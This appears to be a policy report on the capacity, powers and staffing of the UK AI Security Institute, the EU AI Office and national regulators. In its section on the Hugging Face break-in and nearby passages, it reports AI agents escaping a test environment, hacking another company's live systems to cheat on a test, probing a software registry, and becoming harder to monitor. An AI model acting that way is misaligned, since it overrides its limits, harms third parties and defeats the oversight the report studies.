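Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to its benefits. Developers get skilled attackers to test their products without charge, and they can speak frankly because AISI can't fine them for what they reveal. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team. If engineers expected their admissions to be used in enforcement, they would consult a lawyer first. Voluntary access can also be quick and flexible, whereas a statute has to define in advance which models it covers and what developers must hand over. Even the MPs who want new powers want to protect the co-operation.

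One objection is that AISI depends on AI companies' goodwill and so has reasons to avoid losing it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, made the same complaint about private testers. AISI also has financial ties to the companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, and that Microsoft is another backer. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. The new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, a separate body, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the Treasury is spending on it.

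People also move between government and AI companies. After joining the taskforce, Hogarth resolved his own conflict of interest by selling a stake in Anthropic, a sale that turned out to be very costly for him. Onwurah's letter raises a harder conflict outside AISI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

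None of this has visibly made AISI timid. It published an account of its own failed containment in July, including the attacks by Anthropic's model, and on 29 November its directors gave the prime minister a blunt assessment of the whole industry. But criticising an industry is easier than telling one company, a week before a launch, that its main product isn't safe to sell. Any evidence that AISI had softened or delayed such a finding would be among the results it keeps private.

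The two arguments can be partly reconciled. AISI could remain a research body while a minister or separate regulator held the power to demand access and stop a release if co-operation failed. Developers would probably be less frank with AISI than they are now, because they would know its findings might reach that minister or regulator. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a serious disagreement is, and the institute's own directors have been arguing that the stakes are rising.

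### How AISI does on the five-part test

AISI does well on money, staff and expertise. Its budget is stable and growing, most of its staff work on its main task, and developers act on their findings. Each of these strengths has limits, as the July incident showed, and AISI's work is expanding. In late November the government offered AISI's evaluations to other countries and asked it for new international standards, while AISI was already helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. The extra £120 million may cover all this, but taking on more tasks is how the overloaded agencies described by Knill and colleagues got into trouble.

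AISI's access is good at present but could be withdrawn. Its authority depends on which task is the main one. Its stated purpose is to inform governments, and as an adviser it is not hollow, because it has an audience that CAISI lacks. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham, prime minister since July, quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

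The AI Security Institute has the engineers to test a dangerous model but lacks the authority to keep it from the public. The British government listens to the institute's testers, but it has nothing comparable to the American order of June 2026.

The directors' warning also points to a weakness in the institute's access to models. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Companies do this work internally, with models that may be months from release or may never be sold. If the institute sees a model only shortly before launch, the risk its directors fear most could already have begun.

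## Can the EU's AI Office use the powers it gained in August 2026?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a developer's model and fine the developer if it refuses, whereas AISI can only ask for access. Developers' duties under the AI Act began a year earlier, but until August the Commission's AI Office could only deal with them informally. It now has the strongest formal powers of the three offices, but only about 40 people work in its AI safety unit, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models that a company is still testing.

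### What the Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers set out in the Act. Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if those documents leave questions open, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts formally warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint experts from the panel to do the testing, and can require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can order the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

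The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its tests and safeguards before demanding access or ordering a change. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. This suits a small office, because a negotiated promise usually takes less work than a contested order. But officials still have to judge whether the promised fix would work, and a company that knows more than they do could make a fix sound more effective than it is.

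The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would be more than €9 billion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics say some of those authorities are under-resourced and inconsistent.

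Two of the Office's six units do most of this work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes one as responsible for regulation and compliance and the other, the AI safety unit, as focused on how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Both units also have new duties. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, put the Office in charge of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore has to supervise chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as the models behind them. This is another case of the overload that Knill and colleagues describe.

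### How many people work on the Act?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, counted about 85 staff at the Office in December 2024, only about 30 of whom were implementing the Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act a year earlier but seemed to have spread its recruits across the whole Office. Britain's institute, which had no law to enforce, had more than 150 people by then.

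Later figures are higher but count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest of these for the safety unit.

| Date | Staff | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in the safety unit | Agence Europe |
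| Late July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit | Stan |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit | Politis |

The European Commission's *European AI Office* web page still gave a staff total of "more than 125" in May 2026, while Virkkunen told Parliament that the figure was more than 140. The web page was probably out of date, since its figure matches what Transformer had reported the previous autumn. Virkkunen's figure is the better one for mid-2026.

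The safety unit figures of 36 and just over 40 could differ because a few people joined or left, or because the counts treated temporary staff differently. A New York Times article from late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), again gave about 40. If that is right, a little over 30 people work in the regulation and compliance unit, and about half of the Office's staff are in the two units that matter most for enforcement.

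Reports about new posts also differ. On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people to begin monitoring companies (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). According to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The two reports most likely describe the same posts. If so, the Commission began enforcing the Act with 71 people. The two units would have about 111 by the end of 2027 if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves.

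The Office is small even though it has hired about as many people as originally planned. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for the Office to eventually employ more than 140 people, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The Office reached that size about two years later. But the plan covered all of the Office's work, including promoting AI, and the Commission made it before models could break into other companies' computers.

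### How many would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised to expand the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to 200 people, and Voss used that team as his benchmark. His target was therefore based on a political comparison rather than an estimate of the work involved.

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers only the people who supervise models, whereas Transformer expected the entire Office to reach 160 by the end of 2025. Even if everyone in the two units supervised models, the expected 111 staff would leave the Commission 49 people short of Pour Demain's target, with three years to hire them.

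The illustrative programme earlier in this report needed 36 evaluators to test 15 new models a year, and the whole safety unit has roughly that many staff. But some of them have to read companies' documents, follow up incidents and write guidance. An enforcement office also needs more time per model than a research institute such as AISI, which can correct its report if it makes a mistake in a test. A company's lawyers can use a mistake by the AI Office to challenge a fine, so the Office has to document each step and answer the company's objections.

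### Why posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In autumn 2025 the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU officials pay little tax, which raises their take-home pay, but the top of the range was still only about three-fifths of AISI's £145,000 ceiling. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blames rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to make a better offer.

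The Office is at a disadvantage to AISI because it can hire only EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of those people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Pressure to balance 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. Baneth doubts that any rule requires this balance and thinks it is an unspoken political preference. If so, the Commission could relax it without changing the law.

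Slow hiring has also affected senior posts. Applications for the job of lead scientific adviser, who helps the Office to evaluate models, closed in December 2024. In autumn 2025 that post was still empty, and the safety unit had no head. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as scientific adviser by the time enforcement began, but the Office had spent most of its preparation period without one.

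The new posts are contract positions, which in EU institutions usually run for a fixed term. They may be quicker to create than permanent posts, but they are less attractive to people who already have secure jobs. The Office may also lose staff soon after they have learned how to run an investigation.

At least two staff left the Office for AISI in 2025. That is a small share of its 125 staff, but it would matter a lot if both came from the safety unit. The Office can evidently attract good people too, though not quickly. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined from AISI, Simon Möller came from Google, and Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, had worked at Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

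### The first four months

The Office first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. It sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, found the request less simple than its title suggested. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

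Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She didn't name the companies but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

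The Commission separately sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

By then, Commission officials were already discussing the summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July. In October, Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to those incidents and adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and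 monitoring, which closely match the August requests, so she may have been describing those rather than a second round.

The Commission did send both companies further questions by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that AISI documented in December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives these details in its summary of an article by the news outlet Rapporteur.

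As far as public reports show, the Office had not carried out a formal evaluation, ordered a company to change a model or imposed a fine by early December. In an open letter, Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

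Four months without a fine is not unusual. The largest platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. He also notes that the team handling them was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

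The Office has shown so far that it can ask questions on a fairly large scale. Much of that work needs lawyers and administrators, who are easier to find than people who can check whether what a company says about its model is true.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, carrying out the whole attack autonomously. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents had acted in unexpected ways during an internal test, some running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a powerful model that the company had not released.

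The agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI to do anything, because its powers were still days from taking effect. But the companies' duties had applied for almost a year. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI did notify the Office. Yet Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived at about the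 same time as the post, or if the Office didn't pass it on.

It is unclear how much further the Act reaches. It generally exempts companies' pre-release testing of models, which is why the New York Times article that Uuk summarises described the break-in as a murky area for enforcement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape a test environment, and lawyers contest the Act's reach in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

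The exemption is sensible for ordinary research, since a company shouldn't have to satisfy a regulator each time it tries out a prototype, but it is much harder to defend when the experiment damages somebody else's computers. The Commission could argue that an attack on a live platform is no longer a test, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI had to manage the model's risks wherever it ran. OpenAI could reply that it was testing, and that the second model had never been on the EU market.

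*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the company could claim that it did not have to report it to the AI Office, even though such a model may be more capable than any on sale.

### What more staff would not fix

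Only a court ruling or a change in the law would settle whether the Act covers that case, however many engineers the Office hires. Commission guidance could help in the meantime, but a company could challenge the Commission's interpretation.

The duty to report incidents is similarly weak, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report with the AI Office. It also hadn't reported a case in which its agents used a German-language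 website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

With a clearer threshold, companies would know what to report, but the Office would still have to find out when they failed to report it. In the RubyGems case, outsiders found the evidence. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and others for the public and for firms that build on the models. These may bring in information that the Office could never collect itself, but someone then has to check which tips are true.

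Staffing is the main constraint on other questions. The Office can already demand access to the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use and test whether OpenAI's new safeguards work. It can also ask for records of the July incident and check them against the company's public account. The exemption doesn't prevent the testing and may not prevent the records request. But both tasks require people who can read large volumes of agent activity and notice what the company missed. Even Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched its own transcripts.

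The two problems also make each other worse. Where the law is unclear, a small office's lawyers have to spend time defending its right to investigate before its engineers can look at the model. A well-staffed office could bring a test case even at the risk of losing it.

### Borrowing other people's experts

The Commission has responded to doubts about its capacity by announcing the new posts and using external evaluators. Virkkunen has said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the department that contains the AI Office.

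The largest source of outside expertise is the Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members chosen by the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. It first met shortly before enforcement began. The panel can trigger an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. National authorities can also ask for its help, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

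The panel's sixty experts are advisers rather than full-time staff, so their number can't be compared directly with the safety unit's headcount. Assuming each expert works 20 days a year and a full-time evaluator works 200, the panel would supply 1,200 days of work, equivalent to about six full-time evaluators. A few members may give much more time. Christoph also warns that few independent people are qualified to assess a frontier model. Many of those who are qualified have worked for the developers or might like to, so the Office has to check for conflicts of interest.

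Outside experts are most useful when the Office already knows what to ask. A biologist from the panel can judge in a few days whether a model's instructions for handling a pathogen are dangerous. But the Office's own staff have to commission the test, arrange secure access, combine the results and defend them if the company appeals. Hiring contractors doesn't remove that work, and a large programme of outside testing would increase it.

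Access to models has been a problem for the AI Office, even with outside evaluators. AISI published its findings on Mythos within six days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. The AI Office and its evaluators struggled to get the model, and Stan reports that Anthropic agreed to share it only in June. Virkkunen promised that such access would become mandatory in August. That should hold for a model on sale in the EU, but Mythos was not on general sale when the Office first wanted it, so the dispute over unreleased models could arise here too.

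### Will the Commission use its powers?

CAISI and AISI can report a danger, but neither can order a company to act on it. The AI Office can, if the Commission is willing to back it. The office belongs to a Commission department that also promotes European technology, so it isn't an independent regulator. The commissioners who decide on fines also deal with trade and foreign policy.

In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue that the Commission is caught between policing companies and courting their home governments. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. After the hacking incidents, Voss told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. His criticism and Zenner's are not entirely independent, because Zenner runs Voss's office.

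In the last week of July, however, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros, according to McNeil, even though earlier antitrust fines had already annoyed Trump. The Commission is evidently willing to punish American companies when it has a case it trusts. Its competition officials have decades of precedents for building such cases, while the AI Office has none. A lack of evidence may therefore explain the AI Office's caution just as well as a lack of nerve does, and more evaluators would help it gather that evidence.

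### Applying the five-part test

The Office's funding is the hardest part to judge. Transformer cites an estimate by the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that the Office started with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million. These are founding sums, so they don't show what either office can spend in a year. The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, when the new posts are due to open, so many of the recruits will soon depend on a budget that governments haven't yet agreed on.

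Staffing is the AI Office's clearest weakness. When enforcement began in August 2026, its two main units had 71 people, and the Commission thought they needed about 40 more. Their credentials look respectable, but the Office has yet to publish anything comparable to the tests from CAISI and AISI, which outsiders can examine.

The AI Office has a legal right of access to models on the EU market, which the US and UK offices lack. To prevent an incident like the one in July, it would need to see a model early, and it can't count on that. Its authority is the strongest of the three because a company can lose access to the EU market for defying the Commission.

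The AI Office has enough capacity to make companies document what they do, but still too little to check independently whether the most capable models are safe, and it may not gain enough in time. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber abilities would grow about tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2027, when the last of the new recruits might arrive.

The Office could, however, evaluate one model already on sale without waiting for a new law or those recruits. If it hasn't done so by the summer of 2027, a year after it gained the power, neither the exemption for testing nor slow hiring will be a sufficient excuse.

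## What happens when existing regulators get AI duties without the money?

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but most of the AI Act concerns what people build with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. National authorities police most of that. Most countries gave the job to telecoms regulators, data protection authorities and product inspectors that already had plenty to do, instead of creating a new body. Britain also relied on existing regulators, but ministers asked them to take on AI without passing a law.

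### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems once they are on sale. It can demand a company's documents, data sets and source code, and fine the company for breaking the rules. A notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. High-risk systems are those used where a mistake could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights.

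*Article 70* of the EU AI Act requires governments to give these authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. Each government must review these needs every year and report to the European Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations.

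The Article sets no minimum number of posts and provides no EU money, and each government assesses for itself whether it has provided enough. This is closer to the American legal meaning of "unfunded mandate" than anything CAISI has faced, because one level of government imposes a duty on another and leaves it to find the money. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on what the country already had.

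### How many countries were ready?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that many had either not announced a choice or not yet put it into law.

EU countries were slow to name their AI Act authorities. In March 2026, the European Parliament's researchers found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which contains the list, marked three of those eight as awaiting a final national decision. The Future of Life Institute, which counted completed appointments, found that by 17 June 2026 nine countries had named both kinds of authority and twelve were partway through. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Germany's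 law on the AI Act took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

A later survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), looks more encouraging. It mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries by September and classed only about two countries' arrangements as undefined. But it seems to record which body a country has lined up, whether or not that body can legally act yet. For example, it classes Austria and Belgium as having a settled model of oversight, although neither had appointed an authority as of June.

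Appointing authorities may still leave gaps in oversight. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law named three authorities in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and nowhere for people to complain. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act then in force, not the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026.

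All 27 countries, by contrast, have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as ombudsmen. Those bodies gain the power to request documents, which costs a government little. An authority that has to inspect products needs staff, so naming one probably starts an argument about who will pay for them.

Governments were also late to make appointments under the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing. Agence Europe reported that the Commission had begun legal proceedings against 18 countries for failing to appoint a co-ordinator. Fourteen of them were also among the 18 that hadn't finished their AI appointments by June 2026. The Commission can start similar proceedings over the AI Act. These might make a government name an authority, but it would be much harder to prove in court that the authority had too few inspectors.

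### What Germany and Ireland provided

Germany published unusually detailed cost estimates. The government's bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), gives most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. The table shows the extra posts and yearly costs, including overheads, that the government expected in March 2026.

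| Federal body | Extra posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €12.5m |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5m |
| Central office for security agencies' IT | 8 | €1.5m |
| Data protection commissioner | Not stated | €1.0m |
| Institute for occupational safety | 5 | €1.0m |

Ten of the Bundesnetzagentur's 43 posts are for support staff. About half its money would pay for running costs such as computer systems and a "sandbox", where companies can test AI products under supervision. Even so, the four bodies with stated figures would gain 69 posts, nearly three times the upper end of the Commission's 2021 estimate.

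The bill provides no new money for these posts. Each ministry must cover the cost from its own part of the federal budget, and the government left the details to later budget rounds. A ministry that gets no increase would have to take the money from something else.

States and municipalities would also bear about two-thirds of the cost of this EU duty, or €33.1 million of the €49 million a year that the federal government expected public administration to spend. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, warned that they would have to build up extra expertise to enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. In its opinion, published by the Bundestag, it asked the government to consider giving that task to the Bundesnetzagentur. KI Bundesverband, an AI industry association, doubted in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that every state data protection authority could supply the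 necessary staff.

On 1 January 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur had the equivalent of 34 full-time staff supervising the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together, out of about 1,283 in telecoms, according to a government reply published by the Bundestag. If funded, the 33 new specialist posts would roughly double that group. The government declined to predict the agency's budget because future budget rounds would decide it.

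An earlier draft may have provided for more posts. *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025), by the digital industry association BVDW, refers to a plan to expand the Bundesnetzagentur to 129 posts by 2027. If that figure is comparable to the 43 in the bill, the government cut its plan by two-thirds in a few months, but the 129 may include existing posts. BVDW thought even 129 might be too few for such complex work, and hard to fill because AI specialists are scarce.

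Germany's bill also limits the regulator's authority in a way that more money would not fix. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax or customs authority is breaking the Act with an AI system used for taxes, it can use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two can't agree by a set date, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry would then be supervising its own officials, which is hard to reconcile with Article 70's requirement that authorities act independently.

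Ireland prepared better than most countries, at least on paper. It gave AI duties to 15 existing bodies, and in September 2025 its government said Ireland was one of the few countries that were fully ready, according to Euronews (2025). In July 2026 it passed a 139-section law giving those bodies powers that include warning notices, product seizures, fines and prosecution.

The same law set up the AI Office of Ireland to co-ordinate the 15 bodies and give them shared access to technical experts. The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's announcement, *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), included no budget or headcount, so it doesn't show how many experts the bodies will share. The new office must also promote AI adoption. *Irish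 Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, mentions an intention to make the office a market surveillance authority as well.

### A delay without new money

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them. Matheson gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first covers most of the uses people worry about, such as hiring and credit, and the second covers AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

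The Commission gave two main reasons for the delay. National authorities were late, and so were the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The Act requires a high-risk system to be sufficiently accurate, for example, but a standard has to define how to measure accuracy for a particular kind of product. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the legal requirement, and an inspector can check its work against the same document. Without a standard, the inspector has to decide what is good enough and defend that decision against the company's experts. Late standards would therefore have meant more work for authorities already short of staff.

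Postponing the rules was a reasonable response to this problem, and companies had good grounds to complain about rules that nobody could yet interpret. But the delay also rewarded governments that were late. Countries that had ignored the 2025 deadline gained 16 months before their inspectors had to deal with most high-risk systems, while those that had hired early were paying staff whose main task had been postponed.

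The Omnibus changed very little in Article 70. In the version in force from July 2026, the Commission marks only the paragraph on advice to smaller companies as amended. Governments must still provide adequate resources, and the Article still includes no funding to help them. But the Omnibus moved some work from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which had its own staffing difficulties.

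National authorities have duties in the meantime. The Act's bans on practices such as manipulative AI have applied since February 2025, and chatbots have had to disclose that they are not human since August 2026. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Board, where national governments meet, was still comparing experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices. From December 2027, authorities will also receive, and have to read, assessments in which certain organisations that use high-risk systems explain how each system could affect people's rights.

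Governments must next report on their authorities' resources by 2 August 2027, four months before the main high-risk rules apply. That is too little time to hire many specialists if a report shows a shortage. A small country that needed 20 more people would have to find about €2.9 million a year if each cost the same as the German posts, roughly €145,000 excluding computer systems. It would probably have settled its 2027 budget already.

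### Britain's plan and the £10 million

Rishi Sunak's government published its plan for regulating AI in a white paper of March 2023. It rejected a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- ways to contest a decision and obtain redress.

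The principles had no legal force at first. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to take account of them later, but had not done so when they lost the July 2024 election. Regulators could therefore act against an AI system only if existing laws gave them the power to.

In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. Split equally among ten regulators, that would be £1 million each, enough to pay about seven engineers for a year at AISI's maximum salary, but not to cover their pensions or equipment. The year before, the government had given its central AI taskforce £100 million.

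In May 2024 the Commons science committee judged the £10 million clearly insufficient, comparing it with what leading AI developers earned in Britain alone. The comparison shows the imbalance but is a poor guide to what regulators need. It would be better to count the AI systems each regulator has to examine and estimate how long each would take, as the Institute for Progress did for CAISI's tests.

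Regulators' ability to pay for AI work has since depended largely on where their ordinary income comes from. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, charges fees to the industries it regulates. It is well equipped by British standards, with about 60 AI experts among more than 100 technology specialists in 2025, by its own count. But most of them support its wider work, especially under the Online Safety Act, and the figure doesn't show how many examine AI systems full time.

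The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has roughly a thousand staff and gets most of its money from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data. The government raised those fees by about 30% in February 2025. The extra income has to support all of the ICO's data protection work, including its work on AI.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law, so it would be a natural place to take a complaint about a biased hiring system. It can't charge employers a fee, and its government grant stayed at about £17 million a year from 2016 to 2024, while inflation cut the grant's value by about a quarter. Its 2024 AI plan concentrated on a few subjects, including recruitment and police use of facial recognition. The white paper had asked every regulator to apply the fairness principle, but the EHRC, which had the most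 expertise in discrimination, had less money to do so than Ofcom or the ICO.

### How overloaded regulators ration their work

Knill and colleagues' research on overload suggests that these regulators will decide for themselves which duties to neglect. They can neglect AI duties in three ways, all of which seem sensible to their staff.

A regulator can save money by waiting for complaints instead of searching for problems, and the Commission's guidance for the AI Act calls complaints "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement". But people complain only about harm they can see. Suppose a hiring system marks down applicants over 50 by a few points. Each of them gets an ordinary rejection, as most applicants do, and has no reason to suspect the software. Only someone who compared thousands of scores would see the pattern, and usually only the employer or the system's maker has those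 scores.

Complaints are more useful when the harm is obvious. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app after its facial recognition checks repeatedly failed to match his photographs, so he knew software was involved. The EHRC and a trade union helped fund his case, which was settled in March 2024. Supporting one claimant is much cheaper than investigating a company, but a settlement sets no precedent, and other couriers still can't tell how often the system makes these mistakes.

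Publishing guidance is another way to stretch a small budget. One good document can help thousands of companies that want to obey the law, whereas an inspection deals with one. Austria opened an AI service desk to help people understand the Act, but by June 2026 it still hadn't appointed an authority to enforce it. In Britain, Ofcom, the ICO and two other regulators, but not the EHRC, ran a joint advice service for companies with new AI products, with about £2 million from the government. Guidance has less effect on companies that would rather not comply, unless they think a regulator might check.

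In 2024 the ICO published audits of companies that make AI tools for finding and selecting job candidates, which revealed problems that rejected applicants could hardly have discovered themselves. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them. However, these companies had agreed to be audited, so they may have been more careful than the rest of the industry.

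Regulators can also choose cases that are easy to prove. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record when more than 2,000 employees came to work. The ICO didn't need to examine how accurate the technology was, because the company could have used something less intrusive, such as swipe cards. Its case against Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service, was much harder. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides spent more than three years arguing over whether British law applied. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025.

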